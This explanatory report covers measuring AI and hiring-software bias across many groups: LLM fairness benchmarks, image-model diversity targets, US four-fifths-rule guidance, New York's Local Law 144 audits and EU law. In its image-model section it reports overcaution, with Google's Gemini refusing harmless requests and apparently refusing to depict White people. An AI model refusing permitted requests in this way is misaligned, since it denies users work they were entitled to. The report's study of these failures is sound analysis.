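A model's gender bias may indicate its racial bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the name. Models that favoured Black-coded names also tended to favour women's names, and the only model that favoured White-coded names also favoured men's. For race, however, the test compared only Black-coded and White-coded names. *FairLens* (2026) tested eight models that interpret images and found that the order of the racial groups differed between models. In its hiring tasks, a language model used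 as a judge rated 18.4% of answers about White people as biased, compared with 15.4% of those about Black people. The gap between age groups was wider, with 21.5% for older people and 15.8% for younger people.

Other tests of age bias give conflicting results. In *BiasLab* (2026), nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when they rated general statements about whom to hire, a preference that US federal law permits. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), one age test gave large scores with opposite signs for different models, so the average was close to zero. On another age test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates by age, so they had no usable score.

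The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of religious groups. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) covered 14 groups, from Catholics and Sunni Muslims to Sikhs and atheists. A simulated user from one group asked 20 models for thoughts on moving to another. Two groups would give two ordered pairs, while 14 give 182, for a total of 3,640 responses across the models. Another model rated each response from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

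Every model was asymmetric. On average, the models favoured joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths over leaving them, but favoured leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The average for Buddhism was close to neutral because some models favoured it and others disfavoured it. Israelsen and colleagues don't treat every asymmetry as bias, because religions differ in how much they demand of members and whether they accept converts at all. Swapping one religion for another therefore changes more than the group, as in the organist example.

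### How the test changes the answer

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a fairness test is obvious. The benchmark has 600 appeals for financial help, with names signalling four races (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and two genders. Fourteen models divided $10,000 among several appeals at a time. In the transparent version, the appeals differed only in the names. The disguised version also varied the people's circumstances, in a balanced pattern that let Lukk separate out the effect of the names.

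| Average gap | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Race | $36 | $121 |
| Gender | $25 | $102 |

In the transparent version, most models gave everyone the same amount. The gaps in the disguised version look similar for race and gender, but four people shared the money in the race comparison and only two in the gender comparison, so the gap is about 5% of the average award for race and 2% for gender. Some of the increase from the transparent version may be noise, since the disguised appeals give the models more reasons to vary their awards. Still, an employer that tests its software only with identical CVs could easily miss a disparity among real ones.

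The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian people over White people when rating one appeal at a time, but placed Asian people slightly behind White people when ranking appeals side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) likewise found that the choice between rating and ranking could matter as much as the applicant's group.

The largest recent null result comes from medicine. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) presented the same patients to 17 models in 24 configurations, varying the patients' race across four groups and their sex across two. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Differences in pain ratings were reliably below one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the first part of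 the study could not rule out differences of around 20 percentage points. The models also gave the same White male patient a high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model, so a hospital should test the exact model and settings it uses.

None of these tests of race covers all six of the employer's groups. Lukk acknowledges leaving out Indigenous, Middle Eastern and mixed-race people, among others. The difficulty is finding names or other details that realistically signal that an applicant is, for example, Native American. Sample size is not an obstacle, because a researcher can generate as many fictitious applicants as they like.

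### What mix of people an image model should show

Image models raise a different problem, because a prompt such as "a job applicant" leaves the person's group open. Suppose the employer wants 600 pictures of applicants for its website. It could aim for equal numbers from each group or for each group's share of its applicant pool:

| Group | Equal shares | Shares of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 300 |
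| Men | 300 | 300 |
| White | 100 | 360 |
| Hispanic | 100 | 108 |
| Black | 100 | 78 |
| Asian | 100 | 42 |
| Two or more races | 100 | 9 |
| Native American | 100 | 3 |

For gender, equal shares and the pool's proportions give the same target, so nobody has to choose between them. They would differ for nurses, most of whom are women. For race, equal shares would show 33 times as many Native American people as the pool's proportions would, and fewer than a third as many White people. Equal shares also depend on how the employer draws the groups. If it split Asian applicants into Indians and Koreans, there would be seven groups with about 86 pictures each, and the number of Asian people would rise from 100 to 171, while the target based on the pool's proportions would stay at 42.

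Whether a model's output matches population shares is hard to check for small groups. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared US population shares with the religions that language models gave to invented people. Of 50 men that the model Command R+ described, 44 were Christian, six had no religion and none was Muslim. But Muslims are about 1% of the US population, so a random sample of 50 people from that population would contain none about 60% of the time.

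Using population shares as the target also requires choosing a population, and the right one depends on the prompt. A picture of football players might represent the world, one country or a particular team. Some prompts fully specify the population, such as those that name an ethnic group or ask for a historical scene.

Google's Gemini failed on prompts of this kind in February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to show White people. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

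Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. According to Raghavan, the tuning did not allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, and the model became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests. He wrote that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for people in a particular historical context should get an accurate image, and denied that Google had meant to exclude any group.

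The account doesn't include Google's target mix, so outsiders can't tell whether that target was reasonable. But the first failure would have occurred with either equal shares or population shares, because both are wrong for a picture of Vikings. A workable constraint has to set shares separately for each kind of prompt, and set none for some kinds.

### Whether models should recognise group differences

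In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) see the Gemini images as a symptom of a wider mistake of treating every distinction between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups identically. Yet the correct answer to some questions depends on the group. A US clothing store that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews.

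They wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each, half of which call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. Four of the benchmarks concern facts, such as law and demographics, and four concern values, such as which stereotypes do more harm. There are two scores:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the correct group.
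- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those correct answers divided by all the answers in which the model makes a distinction, except wrong ones on the first 1,000 questions.

A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

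Of ten models from 2024, the two that did best on older fairness tests scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructing models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. With that instruction, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was. Wang and colleagues didn't report results by attribute, so their study can't show whether models handle these distinctions worse for race or religion than for gender.

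There is a good case for uniform treatment too, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of it. Anyone can test for uniform treatment by swapping groups, without first settling which differences are legitimate. A model that makes distinctions in the wrong place discriminates unfairly and presents group differences as fixed. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so the models also made more distinctions where they shouldn't. Some of the benchmarks also rest on contested values. One assumes that certain groups deserve extra effort to increase their numbers in an occupation, and many people reject that view.

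Models also make the opposite error of insisting on equality where it doesn't belong. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) told models to pick a single candidate, but still got verdicts that the candidates were equal. In hiring and housing, 46% of those verdicts mentioned demographics or discrimination.

Uniform treatment is the better default for decisions about individuals, because an employer has no good reason to score a CV differently when "church" is changed to "mosque". It is a poor rule for factual questions whose answers differ between groups. If the employer uses a language model to schedule interviews, the model should account for the fact that early Friday afternoon is a bad time for many Muslim applicants and Saturday is a bad day for observant Jews. The employer can check the scoring by changing the religion mentioned in a CV, but it has to check the scheduling against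 the facts about each religion.

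## Auditing many groups under the law

US rules on employment audits settle several choices that earlier sections left to the employer, including which group to compare the others with and when to exclude a group. They do this for race and sex but not for age or religion. European law leaves nearly all of these choices open.

### The Uniform Guidelines

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Justice Department and two other federal agencies adopted together in 1978. The current text (EEOC, 2024) lists five racial and ethnic groups: Black, American Indian, Asian (including Pacific Islanders), Hispanic and White. It has no group for people of two or more races, so the fictitious employer would have to put its 150 multiracial applicants in another group or leave them out.

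The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a companion to the Guidelines, applies the rule to an example with four groups. The rates are 60% for White people, 51% for Black people, 48% for Hispanic people and 45% for American Indians. The ratios for the last three are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact. (A ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.)

Comparing every group with the group that has the highest rate settles the choice of reference group. It also makes a summary measure unnecessary, because one failing group is enough. The fictitious employer has three failing groups: Hispanic, Black and Native American applicants.

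An employer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. Under the Guidelines, it must then show that its selection procedure is valid, for example that it predicts job performance, and must look for equally valid alternatives with less adverse impact.

A difference in selection rates can count as adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.8, if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Suppose an employer's ban on people with arrest records lets through 96% of White applicants and 90% of Hispanic applicants. The ratio is 0.94, but the ban disqualifies Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often as White applicants, and the agencies would treat that as adverse impact. The fictitious employer's result for women (0.89) also needs further examination, because the gap of 3.4 percentage points is nearly four standard errors. Someone whose constraint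 keeps the ratio for gender above 0.8 may still have to explain the difference.

### Small groups in the Guidelines

Employers don't have to assess every group. The section on records in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) calls for a yearly assessment of each group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the applicable workforce. For hiring, the agencies add groups that make up more than 2% of applicants. Native American people are only 0.5% of this employer's applicants, but it must still assess them if they are, for example, 10% of the local labour force. This makes sense, because a shortage of applicants there could be a sign that the employer has put people off. The employer must keep records on every group, including those it doesn't have to assess.

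The best argument for a minimum group size is that an employer can easily fail the four-fifths rule by chance when some groups are small. If all six of the employer's racial groups had the same true selection rate of 28.7%, the employer would still fail the rule on race more than half the time, because one of the two smallest groups would by chance have an unusually high or low observed rate. Without those two groups, it would fail less than 1% of the time. On sex, with 5,000 women and 5,000 men, it would almost never fail by chance.

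The Guidelines also call for caution about small numbers in general. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), so the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies would not infer adverse impact from these figures alone.

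The employer's Native American result is sturdier than that, since the employer would have to move seven interviews from Asian to Native American applicants before the order reversed. The results of significance tests are less clear. The gap between the Native American and Asian rates is just over two standard errors, but the gap between Native American applicants and everyone else is only 1.4 standard errors. The first figure overstates the evidence because the auditor chose Asian applicants for the comparison after seeing that they had the highest rate. In doubtful cases, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.

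The Guidelines also favour the employer by not requiring it to compare combinations of race and sex, such as Black women with White men. The agencies reason that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup, but fairness gerrymandering shows how this guess can be wrong.

The employer also starts with the whole selection process. If its final hiring figures show no adverse impact, the agencies usually won't examine the interview software separately. Applicants can still challenge the software, because the Supreme Court rejected this "bottom line" argument as a defence in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

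The Guidelines expressly exclude age. They protect religious groups but don't require employers to keep records by religion, so there are usually no rates to compare.

### Are the Guidelines still in force?

They are apparently still in effect, although the federal government now considers them unlawful. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, describes them as "still in effect today" but concludes that they are unconstitutional. The EEOC's proposal to rescind them was with the White House in October 2026, and there is no sign of a final rule since.

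The retreat began in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory from their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. After the June 2026 opinion, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, deleted the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

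The statute itself has not changed. Since 1991, Title VII has set out three steps for a disparate-impact claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that causes less disparity.

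The Office of Legal Counsel would make the second step easy for employers to meet and the first and third hard for applicants. In its view, a practice should create liability only if it has no plausible connection to the job, and any alternative an applicant proposes must serve the employer equally well. It argues that a test more favourable to applicants pushes employers towards racial quotas, since "virtually every employment practice" has some adverse impact on some group.

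This argument has some merit, because false alarms become more likely with more groups. That supports requiring better evidence than a single ratio, and the Guidelines already allow for chance. It gives much less support for requiring signs of intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court created disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, as the Office acknowledges.

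In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the opinion "does not have the force and effect of law", but the firm expects defendants to use the opinion's arguments. Those arguments might succeed, because the Office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read similar limits into voting rights law. Applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case are doing. The Office left age out of the opinion, reasoning that the Constitution treats age classifications less strictly.

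The Office's position is most awkward for auditors after the audit, because it considers even a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. The Office still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of discrimination, so measuring six selection rates is legally much safer than adjusting them.

Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, disagrees with the administration about nearly all of this in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She sees disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring to account, and says the test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Under that test, an employer that finds a disparity can check whether each of its criteria predicts performance and drop the ones that don't, which gives it a reason for the change that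 has nothing to do with race.

### New York City's Local Law 144

While federal agencies were retreating, New York City already required audits by race and sex. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, which score or select people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results.

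The rules in New York City's *Bias Audit* work like this for software that selects people:

1. The auditor sorts applicants by sex and by the seven racial and ethnic categories of the EEO-1 form.
2. The auditor calculates every group's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate.
3. The auditor repeats the calculation for each combination of race and sex, which makes 14 groups.
4. The auditor states how many people are missing from the calculations because their sex or race is unknown.

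The law requires the employer to publish its ratios but sets no minimum, so the employer could report 0.59 and go on using the software.

The third step, crossing race with sex, goes further than the Guidelines and can change the result substantially. Suppose the employer selected 36% of its 350 Asian men and 22% of its 650 Black women. The ratio for Black women is 0.61, compared with 0.71 for all Black applicants. Like any split, crossing race with sex can never raise the lowest ratio if the auditor reports every group.

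Under the rules, though, the auditor doesn't have to report a ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the employer's pool, that covers the 50 Native American applicants (0.5%) and the 150 of two or more races (1.5%). Leaving out both groups raises the lowest ratio by race from 0.59 to 0.71.

The exclusion removes only the group's ratio. The summary must still give the number of people in the excluded group, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding them. A reader can therefore divide 20% by 34% and get 0.59, but someone who looks only at the column of ratios will miss that figure.

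The city's 2% threshold also differs from the federal one in that it applies only to the data in the audit, while the threshold in the Guidelines applies to the labour market as well. An employer that attracts hardly any Native American applicants in an area where many live could therefore exclude them from a New York audit but not from a federal assessment.

Crossing race with sex pushes more groups below the threshold. In the city's own worked example, the 119 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants make up 4.6% of the total, too many to exclude, but the 32 women among them make up only 1.2%. Every ratio by sex or race alone is at least 0.84. Of the 14 combined groups, only Native American women fall below 0.8, at 0.79. Because there are only 17 of them, an auditor could leave out the only ratio in the example that fails the four-fifths rule. That would be statistically defensible,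 since selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90, but it illustrates that small combined groups are likely to have their results left out.

Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can hide a disparity that appears when an employer picks only the highest scorers. Suppose 50% of White applicants score above the median, and Black applicants' scores follow the same bell curve but sit a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 42% of Black applicants are then above the median, for a ratio of 0.84. If the employer interviews only people who score as high as the top 10% of White applicants, it selects about 7% of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.69.

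The law covers neither age nor religion, so an audit would not show that the fictitious employer selected 17% of applicants aged 60 and over. Even the racial categories are now uncertain, because the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 form, according to the law firm Seyfarth. If the form is abolished, the city may have to write its own list of categories.

### What the published audits contain

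Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues published the fullest study of these audits, *Auditing the Audits*, in 2025. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because they knew of no public city register, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

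Most of the published results would not suggest a violation of the four-fifths rule. Lucas Wright and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in 13 audit reports, where 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. In that study, 20% of the 386 ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups, which are the groups a 2% threshold is most likely to remove.

A pass rate of 96% is weak evidence that hiring software treats groups alike. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their software, so an employer that dislikes its audit results may decide that the law didn't require an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

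Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the data behind the audits. Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, and some combined data in ways that readers could not separate. The city's rules allow the second practice, and their worked example has a vendor supplying an auditor with records from several employers. The average across those employers can then hide a low selection rate for Black applicants at one of them.

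Their most important finding concerns applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Tools that seemed to pass the four-fifths rule could often be in violation of it, depending on who those people were. The city's worked example shows how this happens and why it matters more for race than for sex. The published figures leave out 250 people. The ratio for women is 0.98, and it stays above 0.8 however many of the 250 were women and however many of them the tool selected. The results for race are much more fragile:

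| Group in the city's example | Published ratio | Missing people who could bring it below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | More than 250 |
| Black applicants | 0.84 | 22 |
| Native American applicants | 0.85 | 3 |

The last column assumes that the missing people all belonged to the group in question and that the tool rejected them all. This is a worst case, so a failure there doesn't mean that the tool discriminates. But if adding only three rejected people can turn a pass into a failure, the pass is weak evidence of fairness. The city requires employers to publish how many people are missing but not how many of them the tool selected, so readers can't narrow the range.

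Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about these tools went to the wrong place.

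### Europe names no formula

The EU's AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't give auditors a measure, a list of groups, a threshold or a minimum group size. Where appropriate, a system's instructions must also describe how well it performs for specific groups, but the provider decides which ones.

Discrimination law's test of "particular disadvantage" has no threshold either. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about a Bulgarian company that hung electricity meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district, the Court of Justice held that the disadvantage need not be especially serious.

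Courts have been reluctant to set a numerical threshold for this. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89, the same as the fictitious employer's ratio for women. The Court of Justice, applying an older test for sex discrimination, thought the difference did not look considerable at first sight, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords later held that the gap in this case was large enough, but that the government had justified the rule.

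Without a formula, an EU auditor can look at Indian and Korean applicants separately, use age bands that suit the job, or count a disadvantage to a group that makes up 0.5% of the pool. The auditor need not treat 0.79 and 0.81 as different findings. The drawback is that a provider can choose whichever summary measure makes its system look best.

### What a defensible report contains

A report that would stand up in either system starts with a complete table. For the employer it would look like this, with the 95% interval for each selection rate:

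| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Interval | Impact ratio | Ratio required in New York? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,000 | 1,800 | 30% | 29–31% | 0.88 | Yes |
| Hispanic | 1,800 | 468 | 26% | 24–28% | 0.76 | Yes |
| Black | 1,300 | 312 | 24% | 22–26% | 0.71 | Yes |
| Asian | 700 | 238 | 34% | 31–38% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Two or more races | 150 | 42 | 28% | 21–36% | 0.82 | No |
| Native American | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10–34% | 0.59 | No |

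The counts matter most, because readers can use them to recalculate everything else, including the ratio to the White rate or to everyone else's. If the auditor leaves out a ratio, the group's row should stay, with a note giving the reason. People whose race is unknown need a row of their own that includes how many of them the employer selected. (Privacy may still require the employer to merge very small rows in the public version.)

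The auditor should choose the groups, the comparison and the tolerance before seeing the results, and say so in the report. This also applies to age and religion. The report should list the cut points for age, and may have to say that there are no data on religion. A second table should give results for each combination of race and sex. The report should also state whose applicants the data describe, which dates they cover and whether the figures are for the software's decisions or the final hires.

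Old reports should stay online when new ones appear, so that readers can pool several years of results for the smallest groups.
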